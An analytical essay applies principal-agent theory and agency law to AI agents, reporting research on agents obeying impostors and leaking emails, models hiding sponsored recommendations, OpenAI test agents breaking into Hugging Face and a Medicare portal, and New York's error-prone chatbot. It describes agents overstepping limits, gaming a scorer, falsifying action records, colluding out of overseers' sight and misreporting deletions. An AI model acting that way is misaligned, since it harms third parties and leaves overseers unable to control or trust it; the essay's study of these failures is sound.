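Shapira and colleagues think the agents lacked any reliable model of whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's message and the contents of a document as one sequence of text. Developers can train it to give some parts priority, but nothing in the sequence proves who wrote which part. Human clerks fall for impostors too, but a clerk who has caught one will usually remember it the next day. Ash recognised the false owner in one conversation and accepted the same person in the next.

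An agent called Quinn, which ran on Kimi K2.5, is a harder case for assumption 2. A researcher asked it about work on censorship in language models and about the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Quinn found the information, but its replies broke off with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to Moonshot AI's service. The request was legitimate and no stranger had interfered, yet the developer's rule overrode it, and nobody told the owner that the rule existed.

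Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that such conflicts are built into the technology. The law of agency assumes that one principal instructs one agent, but at least four parties steer an AI agent. The trainer sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The host runs the model and can filter its inputs and outputs. The application developer writes the model's standing instructions and the software around it, and the user makes requests. An employer can only instruct or persuade a human agent, while a trainer produces the dispositions with which an AI agent interprets its instructions (assumption 3). Cheong and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine who "the Principal" is.

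That conclusion goes too far, because shaping an agent doesn't make someone its principal. A law school shapes how a lawyer reasons, and professional rules forbid her to lie for a client, but the client is still her principal. A developer becomes a rival principal when it makes the agent serve the developer's own interests in the task. Moonshot AI's filter comes close to that, but a general rule against forging emails does not. Cheong and colleagues themselves warn that an agent could be dangerous if it ignored its developer's safety rules to please its user.

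### Sponsored flights and shadow principals

Advertising can give an AI agent a second principal with a clear interest in the task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged, but did not require, the model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. A traveller then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price.

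Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of travellers whose details suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a second test, the traveller had already chosen a cheaper airline. Most models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, but note that hiding a sponsorship may breach American rules on deceptive advertising.

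It is not obvious whom the models let down. The booking company wrote the instructions and ran the assistant, so the company was the principal and the traveller was its customer. A shop assistant who recommends the shop's more expensive brand is not disloyal to the shop. By that standard, the models that recommended the cheaper flight served the company less well. The traveller has a stronger complaint if she reasonably believed the assistant was working for her, and a friendly chatbot that conceals its sponsors encourages that belief.

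Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent serves while it appears to work for its user. Users may then act under an "illusion of 'exclusive control'". Stocker and Lehr acknowledge that search engines and social media already have this problem, but expect it to be more serious with AI agents because people will rely on them more. A user whom an agent usually serves well will trust it more, so she can lose more when it serves somebody else.

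A shadow principal is hidden only from the user. The airline and the booking site have a contract, and each knows who the other is. The traveller's problem therefore involves assumption 4, about what she can observe, at least as much as assumption 2. Telling her about the commission would remove much of others' advantage over her.

### The four duties

Cheong and colleagues argue that today's AI agents can fulfil none of a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. A human agent who breaches a duty usually has a motive, such as a bribe, laziness or fear of admitting a mistake, but AI agents fail for other reasons.

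**Loyalty** means acting only for the principal's benefit. A property manager who secretly copies a key for a tenant usually gets something in return, but Ash gained nothing by handing over the 124 emails. For Ash's owner, the result was still the same as a betrayal. Cheong and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for responding to the instructions in front of it, and that the agent cannot verify who wrote them. (They say the 124 emails contained Social Security numbers and medical records, but those came from the separate case with Jarvis.) In the flight experiment, the motive for disloyalty to the traveller was the booking company's, not the agent's.

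**Disclosure** means telling the principal facts they would want to know. A human agent may hide a botched job to avoid trouble. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, and later said that the record was gone. It had removed the names from its files, but they were still in the current conversation. Ash had nothing to gain from the error, which Cheong and colleagues attribute to the agent's poor grasp of its own state. AI agents are also bad at predicting how much text they will use on a job. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which the same model used up to thirty times as much text on one attempt at a coding task as on another.

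Desai and Riedl's reply, that engineers can build reporting into the software, works well here. A log outside Ash's control would have shown that it had reset its own email program and deleted nothing from the server, so the owner would not have had to rely on Ash's account. Somebody would still have had to read the log and notice the relevant line.

**Care** means the competence that is normal for agents in similar circumstances. Courts can judge a surgeon by licensing requirements, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases, but Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no such baseline. Benchmark scores rank models but do not set a standard for acceptable conduct. In one case Ash started two background programs with no stopping point. When a researcher asked what would happen if it did the same for ten files, it correctly described the waste but left the programs running,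 even though, unlike a lazy employee, it saved no effort by doing so.

The missing baseline may be the easiest of these problems to solve. A court could start with what it would expect of a person in the same job. No competent secretary would cut off the office's email to get rid of one message, and that is clear without a professional code. An agent that does a task properly one day and disastrously the next is a harder problem, because its good record is weaker evidence of how it will do the next job than a person's would be.

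**Obedience** means staying within the authority the principal has given, following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones. To fulfil this duty, an agent must be able to tell who is instructing it. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it to warn everybody about an invented person, and Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts. Employees who disobey generally want something different from their employer, but Ash went wrong by obeying the wrong person. Cheong and colleagues also cite studies in which models overlooked instructions, particularly when there were many.

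The evidence on obedience is mixed, however. The agents refused several harmful requests. Ash also obeyed its real owner when the owner was there to intervene. After a researcher had spent over an hour pressing Ash to leave a chat server, the owner told it to stay, and it agreed at once.

### Whether the theory and the law can adapt

Economists might answer that having several principals is nothing new. Since the 1980s they have studied common agency, in which several parties try to influence the same agent. Suppose a human travel agent can book a flight for $1,200 that earns him a commission of $240, or an equally good one for $650 that earns him nothing. If the traveller knows about the commission, she can offer him $241 to book the cheaper flight, which saves her $550 and leaves her $309 better off. The outcome is predictable despite the airline's influence, and in this case the agent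 books the cheaper flight.

That solution works only if the traveller knows what she is bidding against and the agent wants the money. In the flight experiment, the traveller often didn't know, and nobody could pay the model. Wu and colleagues also varied the site's commission between 1% and 20% and told the models the rate. Most models took some account of how much money the traveller had, but they responded inconsistently to the commission, perhaps partly because some already recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time. The conflict between airline and traveller is the same as in the economists' model. But its outcome depends on who writes the instructions and how the developer has trained the AI model to weigh them, so here too the contracts between companies matter more than any bonus.

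The Restatement also has a rule for divided loyalty, under which an agent may serve principals with conflicting interests if all of them give informed consent. A traveller cannot consent to a sponsor she has never heard of, so a company that offers an assistant as the customer's own must disclose any sponsor whose interests conflict with the customer's. The company can follow this rule even if the software does not understand loyalty.

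Desai and Riedl defend agency law in much this way, because they expect engineers to build into AI agents much of what the law demands of people. Cheong and colleagues are closer to this view than their title suggests. They object to transferring the law unchanged because, for example, courts decide whether an employer is liable partly by asking whether the employee was pursuing personal purposes, and an AI agent has none. Cheong and colleagues also want statutes that divide duties among the companies involved, as American law has done for investment advisers since 1940, and records that show which company influenced which behaviour. In the meantime, they want developers to tell users plainly that an AI agent owes them no duty of loyalty.

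Agency law is therefore useful as a list of requirements for companies, and Desai and Riedl are right about reporting and about limits on what an agent can do. Their approach is weakest on obedience. Engineers can build in a duty to obey the owner only if the system can recognise the owner. Shapira and colleagues regard a language model's inability to separate instructions from other text as a structural feature that better engineering will not simply remove. Engineers can check identities outside the model, but a stranger's text can still influence an agent that reads it.

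### What an administrator could have controlled

The owners in the experiment had more control than most administrators have, because they had assembled the agents themselves. A housing office would probably buy a finished product, but it could still decide who may write to the agent, which files the agent can open and which actions need a person's approval.

| Problem | What the deployer and its administrators could do | What only the developer could do |
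|---|---|---|
| Strangers obtain private emails | Block the agent from sending mailbox contents to anyone but its owner | Train the model to resist pressure from whoever is asking |
| An impostor gives orders | Check identity outside the model and require approval for deletions | Train the model to give the owner's instructions firmer priority |
| Programs run without end | Cap running time and spending | Train the model to set a stopping point |
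| Replies break off on political subjects | Choose another model | Remove the filter or disclose it |
| The agent promotes sponsors | Change the instructions, drop the sponsor or label the advertisement | Make the model follow an instruction to serve the customer |

These limits make an agent less useful. An agent that is not allowed to email strangers cannot run a public inbox, which may be what the office bought it for.

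Written instructions gave less control than an administrator might expect. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, and their rates often exceeded 90%. Claude 4.5 Opus, when it answered without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often under every instruction, including those to favour the company. An administrator who tells a model to serve the customer therefore has to test whether the instruction works.

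Such tests are easy to get wrong. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the flight study on twelve models and found that small faults in their own testing software could shift a result by tens of percentage points. Results can also go out of date. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI changed the model without changing its name.

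Maier and colleagues also found that the traveller can reduce sponsored recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison table first. When the user's message included this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open models, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. This helps only people who suspect they need to ask. Stocker and Lehr similarly expect users with less technical skill to be more exposed to shadow principals.

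In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models named such lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 96% of theirs. Maier and colleagues see safety training by the developer as the only remedy left, but they overlook the deployer, which can refuse the lenders' money or leave them out of the instructions.

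Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when Ash wiped its email setup. They name the stranger who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of OpenClaw and the developer of the model, but leave the question open. The owners in the laboratory had deliberately accepted the risk. If a housing office gave an agent the same access to real tenants' emails and let strangers write to it, the administrator who approved this would deserve a large share of the blame, since the danger is now public knowledge and the office could have restricted the agent's access. She would be much harder to blame for a filter like Moonshot AI's, which she could not see or switch off.

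## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running for its own research broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Neither organisation had given the agents a task, whereas the owners in the laboratory experiment had chosen to give an AI agent their email. OpenAI had trained the agents, set their tasks and run them itself, so it was their developer, deployer and principal.

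### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to retrieve a secret string using only that flaw. OpenAI ran the agents in a closed environment to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products to measure the most the models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

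OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both dated 26 August, describe what happened. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis and could remove confidential details from their report.

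Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the flaws cannot be used as the test requires. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave each other notes on an internal service they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

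Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the secret strings without attacking anything. They had also read the paper that describes the test, and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how each agent got its string, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive this check. METR learned that OpenAI had never installed the check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the computed string.

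About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face in search of clues. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets for its users, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

METR concludes that the agents mainly sought to learn how they were being scored. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as one of their reasons, and 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. AI models classified the reasons, and METR did not have time to check the results closely. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but both accounts have the agents trying to pass the test.

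### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian break-in happened first, though nobody knew about it until later. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare portal where researchers look up statistics. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent broke in.

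The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of earlier agent runs. It had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia saw the email the next afternoon. Government documents released on 23 November show that another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

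| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Organisation found out | By 13 July, by itself | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notified the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

### Bad means or a goal of their own

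An AI agent can pursue a goal nobody assigned, or pursue its assigned goal by means its principal would forbid. A principal can deal with such means by restricting and checking what the agent does. An agent with its own goal is harder to manage because it may look for a way around each new restriction.

The Medicare agent was looking for the kind of figures OpenAI had asked for, but it broke into a government system to get them.

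OpenAI has described the Hugging Face case in both ways. Fortune (2026) quotes its early statement that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In its August summary, OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The two descriptions are compatible. OpenAI had assigned the agents to exploit a particular flaw, but they pursued the passing score that was supposed to show they had done so. The agents resemble the council's complaints agent, except that they knew their instructions.

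METR found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. This is better evidence than the laboratory experiment that AI agents act outside their instructions, because Ash had mistaken who was entitled to instruct it.

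Some of the agents' conduct served no assigned goal. Agents that were short on time ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to send information to the others. OpenAI had not asked them to help each other, and one agent wrote this in its reasoning. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which models cooperate through an official tool. Sixty-six of the 100 agents in METR's sample also aimed to get credentials or computing resources for general use, which could serve almost any goal.

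The evidence therefore mostly shows agents using bad means, and a habit of cooperation that training had produced and nobody had asked for. It comes largely from reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not be what produced their actions. METR's inquiry also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The distinction also matters in law if one compares the agents to employees. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a purely personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, who wrote in 2000 that outside science fiction a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own".

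A human researcher who did what the Medicare agent did would have been doing the employer's work badly, and the employer would probably be liable. Hugging Face is a harder case, because OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement and a faked pass would have made it inaccurate. But the Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and an instrument can't abandon its user's work for purposes of its own, which the law calls a "frolic". It is therefore difficult for OpenAI to use that defense for either break-in.

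### Kolt's three remedies

Kolt groups the usual remedies for agency problems by when they apply. Incentive design comes mainly before the agent starts work, monitoring while it works, and enforcement afterwards. He argues that all three might fail because AI agents make decisions that nobody can interpret, and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

**Incentives.** Kolt's main point is that bonuses and penalties rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Yet the Hugging Face agents' instructions included a warning close to a penalty, that any other approach would count as a failure. The agents discussed this warning at length, and it led them to fake compliance.

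At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. METR found successful fakes in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them apparently small tests. An agent that only pursues a score has a reason to falsify its records if it expects the scorer to read them, so those records are not necessarily accurate.

The warning also stopped working on agents that thought they had already failed, just as the fine in the first section worked only on those with something to lose. Agents that had seen a computed string considered themselves disqualified, and others recruited them for risky experiments, reasoning that such agents had no score left to lose.

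Kolt's point about incompetence fits Air Canada's chatbot, but not agents that broke into a well-defended company.

Rewards in training strongly affected how the agents behaved. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but the site had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and was rewarded. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI's own training had produced the disposition, as the failure of assumption 3 would suggest. The company can also change it through later training, which it could not do through a contract with the agent.

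**Monitoring.** The agents often stated plainly that they were breaking the rules, which made their decisions easier to interpret than Kolt expected. OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity during another ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down the internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, when the managers responsible for such incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with each other.

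OpenAI now has AI models read the reasoning of agents in training and testing. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate, but the estimate supports Desai and Riedl's optimism about monitoring.

Kolt's concern about speed and scale fits this incident better. In less than 13 hours the agents went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several parts of Hugging Face's system. METR had about 1,300 records to examine, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made errors that the investigators missed for some time, including a failure to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol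 was lying but could not rule it out, so the investigators also had an agency problem, because they could only partly check Sol's work.

The review that uncovered the Medicare case was even slower. In October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors and spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

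Managers in human organisations can also learn about problems from an employee's colleagues, and with 1,200 employees a manager could hope that somebody would speak up. No agent alerted a human. METR found only three to six that considered it, and their reasons for not doing so included that it wasn't their task and that they had nobody to tell. Some reported problems to the other agents instead. Developers could give every agent a way to reach a person, but it is unclear whether agents would use it.

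**Enforcement.** The legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, in a passage that Kolt quotes, says that legal duties influence an agent partly through the threat of liability afterwards. On 25 July OpenAI stopped running the research model and those derived from it. This prevents them from doing further harm, but there is little reason to think it will deter others. During the attack, one agent told another to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning an almost certain and irreversible failure of its own task, and the other agent accepted.

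Kolt is right that enforcement fails against the agents themselves, but it can work against their developer if somebody discovers what happened and can prove it. Hugging Face caught the intruders but did not know whose they were. Services Australia noticed nothing, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might have stayed undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

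### Organisations that had delegated nothing

Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI and had not asked for any research. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had not given the agents a task either. Neither organisation could choose the agents, set their pay, inspect their work or demand a guarantee. Principal-agent theory offers little to a third party in this position, because all its remedies belong to the principal.

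The theory also leaves out the third party's losses. Agency cost covers only what delegation costs the two sides of the contract, so damage to a third party counts only if someone makes the principal pay for it.

The monitoring formula of Darapaneni and colleagues shows the effect. In the earlier example, the principal did best to review about 22% of actions. Suppose that each unreviewed action has an expected harm of 3 to the principal and 9 to outsiders, and that both harms spread in the same way. The principal still has no reason to review more. But this policy now costs everyone together about 22 per action, of which outsiders bear about 15, while reviewing everything would cost only 10. If a law makes the principal pay for outsiders' losses, the principal's expected harm per unreviewed action rises from 3 to 12, and reviewing everything becomes its cheapest option.

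Without such a law, outsiders must protect themselves. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that organisations there should invest more in safeguards for their websites. That may be sensible, since criminals will use AI agents too, but it means organisations that delegated nothing would pay part of the cost of supervising other people's agents.

### Who answered, and how

On 21 July, a day after finding the connection, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model and stopped training it. Under its new rules, staff must pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

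The company also let outsiders investigate, but it chose the period that METR examined and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned remedies from the inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR could publish its findings but could not impose consequences, so its inquiry provided only the explanatory half of accountability.

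On 6 October Kwon apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had delayed to understand the facts first, and that it would now notify organisations even with partial information. He said staff had treated the matter as a technical one for their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The week before, OpenAI had reported another break-in, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

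Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the Australian government's own systems had missed the break-in, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. The minister responsible asked for the data on the ageing portal to be moved to a better-protected site. The government set up a taskforce, considered compulsory reporting of such incidents and planned an AI safety law for 2027.

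Liability was unresolved in both cases. In October, Australia was still considering whether the break-in had violated its laws. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and intent matters under American hacking law. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, which reports his remark, predicted that the incident would raise questions of liability. OpenAI's plan of action covers security, monitoring, training and incident response, but does not mention compensation. KBC's account of the Sydney hearing records an apology and new precautions, but no offer of payment.

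### Ordinary failures by a developer

Both incidents can also be read as ordinary failures of containment and supervision, which require no new theory of AI agents. On this reading, OpenAI ran a dangerous test with safeguards switched off, gave its agents impossible tasks and relied on a barrier that failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company failed to act on several warnings. On this reading, OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, just as a chemical plant that ignored a leaking valve would be responsible for the leak.

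Existing theory covers much of this. The staff who let the June test continue were human agents with salaries, careers and managers, so all six assumptions held for them. OpenAI had good reasons to want its tests finished and bore only part of the risk to outsiders. Economists would address this familiar problem by making OpenAI liable. Most of the remedies the company announced, such as stronger isolation, faster alerts and clearer authority to stop a test, would suit any hazardous laboratory.

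The reading explains less well why containment was so difficult, because agents, unlike chemicals, can look for weaknesses in their containment and tell each other about them. A developer that supervises its agents like ordinary software will underestimate what they may try, while one that treats them like staff will overestimate how much warnings and penalties restrain them. Kolt's argument supports relying less on the agents' cooperation and more on limits and checks that work without it.

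The ordinary reading of responsibility is persuasive, but it applies differently to the two cases. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, it had already seen agents break out of their limits and take over an internal service, so it had good reason to expect more trouble. On 18 June it had much less warning that an agent researching health spending would break into a government portal. In the Medicare case, OpenAI is easier to blame for its later decision to wait four weeks before telling the agency about a break-in it knew of.

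## New York City's chatbot and delegation inside government

Services Australia had given OpenAI's agent no task, but New York City chose to put a chatbot between its officials and the public. The chatbot repeatedly gave business owners false information about the law. It answered questions but pursued no goals, and it could not file a form, make a payment or plan a next step, so it is a simple case to compare with AI agents.

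### A chatbot for business owners

In 2022 Mayor Eric Adams signed a city council bill for a single website where small businesses could deal with the city. Caribbean Life reports that the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) and the Department of Small Business Services worked together on the site. It became part of MyCity, a larger project to bring city services together online. OTI launched a chatbot there in September 2023, and Adams announced it the following month.

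According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), Microsoft supplied the chatbot's cloud service, OpenAI supplied the language model, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, and a contractor called Nuvalence put the system together. Users typed in a question and got back text with references to city information. The city was the deployer, and the three companies split the work of a developer.

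Reporters tested the chatbot, and The Markup published the results on 29 March 2024 in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. The chatbot had told them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. The city then added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to THE CITY (2024).

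An owner who followed the chatbot's advice on tips would have broken the law herself. Her waiters, as third parties, would have lost money because of a chatbot they had never used.

Weeks before the story appeared, Kevin Kim, the head of Small Business Services, had praised the chatbot at a public panel. He mentioned the Air Canada case, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake, and said, "That can't happen to government." He may have been right in one sense, because American courts are reluctant to hold a government to wrong advice from its officials. When they decline to, whoever trusted the advice bears the loss.

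Adams acknowledged that the chatbot had problems, promised to fix them and kept it online. His chief adviser compared it to early online maps, which also made mistakes and got better. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, said the city was releasing unproven software without oversight (Fortune, 2024).

New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the chatbot. A member of his transition team had seen the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. He said this on 28 January 2026, according to VICE, and the city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February. The reporting helped end the chatbot, but only after almost two years, when the city faced a budget shortfall.

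### What officials knew about the answers

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, examined the whole project in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors and OTI disagreed about how well the chatbot worked, although they were looking at largely the same records.

In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions. Seventy of them clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of those clicks were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. OTI said negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200. The auditors objected that OTI was counting everyone who didn't click as satisfied.

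Neither percentage measures how many answers were wrong. A café owner who is wrongly told that she may keep part of her workers' tips has no reason to click thumbs-down unless she already knows the law. User ratings therefore miss the errors that matter most, so an administrator needs someone who knows the right answers to check the chatbot's responses.

OTI also claimed that over 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors recalculated this for August 2025 using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. OTI's weekly report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers. Yet when the auditors asked about disposing of business waste, the chatbot first responded that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. OTI said it already tested the chatbot for such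 flaws, but its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

Assumption 4, that the principal can observe or judge enough, could easily have held here. Reporters with no access to the software found the errors by typing in questions they knew the answers to. OTI could have had a few labour and housing lawyers do the same every month. Its failure to do so is much stronger evidence that an office running a system may not look hard for its faults than that machines are too opaque to supervise.

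Supervising an AI agent would take more than supervising a chatbot. To check an agent's decision to stop a family's housing payments, a reviewer needs the family's file, the messages the agent read, and a record of what it did with them, as well as the statute. Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can also go wrong in a new way the day after a satisfactory review. A test before launch and a weekly summary might have been enough for a chatbot, but they wouldn't show the office what an agent was doing while it was acting.

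### Users, officials and vendors

*New development* (2026), an article in *Public Money and Management*, identifies three links of delegation that AI agents affect. Users delegate to the agent, senior officials delegate to junior officials who use it, and governments delegate its development to private companies. "Delegation drift" may arise at each link as information becomes more unequal and goals diverge, which can leave new gaps in accountability. MyCity involved versions of all three links, so we can use it to examine what would have changed if the chatbot had been able to act.

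The chatbot's users had to act on its answers themselves, so the owner could open the linked page or ask her accountant before taking her workers' tips. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe a more capable assistant that would find a citizen's data, fill in an application for a housing subsidy and submit it. If that assistant enters the wrong household income on a form in the applicant's name, she may not learn of the mistake until the office demands its money back.

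As with the flight-booking assistant, it would also be less clear whom the system served (assumption 2). The applicant wants the subsidy, and the office wants to pay only people who qualify. Applicants could easily mistake an assistant provided by the office for an independent adviser, like one at a tenants' charity, when it actually follows the office's instructions.

Between senior and junior officials, the problem is knowing whose judgement a decision reflects. New York already has an example in child protection, though it involves a statistical model rather than an AI agent. Since May 2023, on the tenth and fortieth days of investigations, the model has flagged those that look low-risk and might close early. Only deputy directors see its recommendation. They discuss the case with the caseworker, who then decides. To avoid biasing caseworkers, the city does not tell them that the recommendation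 comes from a model.

This is a thoughtful answer to people's tendency to defer to a computer's suggestion. But a caseworker can't challenge a recommendation if she doesn't know where it came from. If a child is later hurt, she can explain why she closed the case, but not why her superior raised it that week.

An AI agent could affect the junior official's work much more, because it could gather the documents, write to the family and draft the decision. Suppose she used to decide 20 housing claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. With an agent preparing the files, her manager expects 200, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. She may no longer have time to examine each claim, and her manager can't tell from her signature whether she did.

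In New York, the link between OTI and its vendors failed for reasons unrelated to AI. OTI had planned to build MyCity with its own staff but had too few people, so it hired about 50 vendors. At a council hearing in September 2024, officials cited 67 contracts and about $60 million, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Contract details and spending for MyCity development* (2024). By October 2025 the total had passed $100 million. One company received $2.5 million under contracts that called for project plans, a roadmap and cost estimates, but OTI could not show the auditors that the company had delivered them. OTI replied that it had never expected such detailed plans.

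All six assumptions hold for a company of that kind, so the city could have used the theory's usual remedies, such as inspecting the work before paying. But these remedies help only if the principal uses them.

A city that buys an AI agent depends on its vendor for a model that the city may be unable to inspect or maintain. OTI's disclosure describes the chatbot's training data as proprietary to the vendor, so the city could not examine it. This hardly mattered for the chatbot, because officials could judge its answers, but it may matter a great deal for an agent that decides whom to investigate for fraud. In March 2025 OTI's head, Matthew Fraser, told the council that his staff should eventually be able to maintain all of MyCity if contractors left (citymeetings.nyc, 2025). City staff can learn to maintain a website and the software around a model, but they can't maintain OpenAI's model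 if OpenAI changes or withdraws it.

### Ethics sinks

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) reject blaming the technology when nobody answers for a harm. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap hidden by the mistaken belief that an AI system is a moral agent, meaning something that can be held responsible for what it does.

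They argue first that an official in a bureaucracy gives up much of her freedom to act on her own convictions, and in return carries little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Citizens can accept this because responsibility passes up a chain that ends with someone they elected. The chain works only if everybody in it responds to penalties, as people do because they value their liberty, income and standing.

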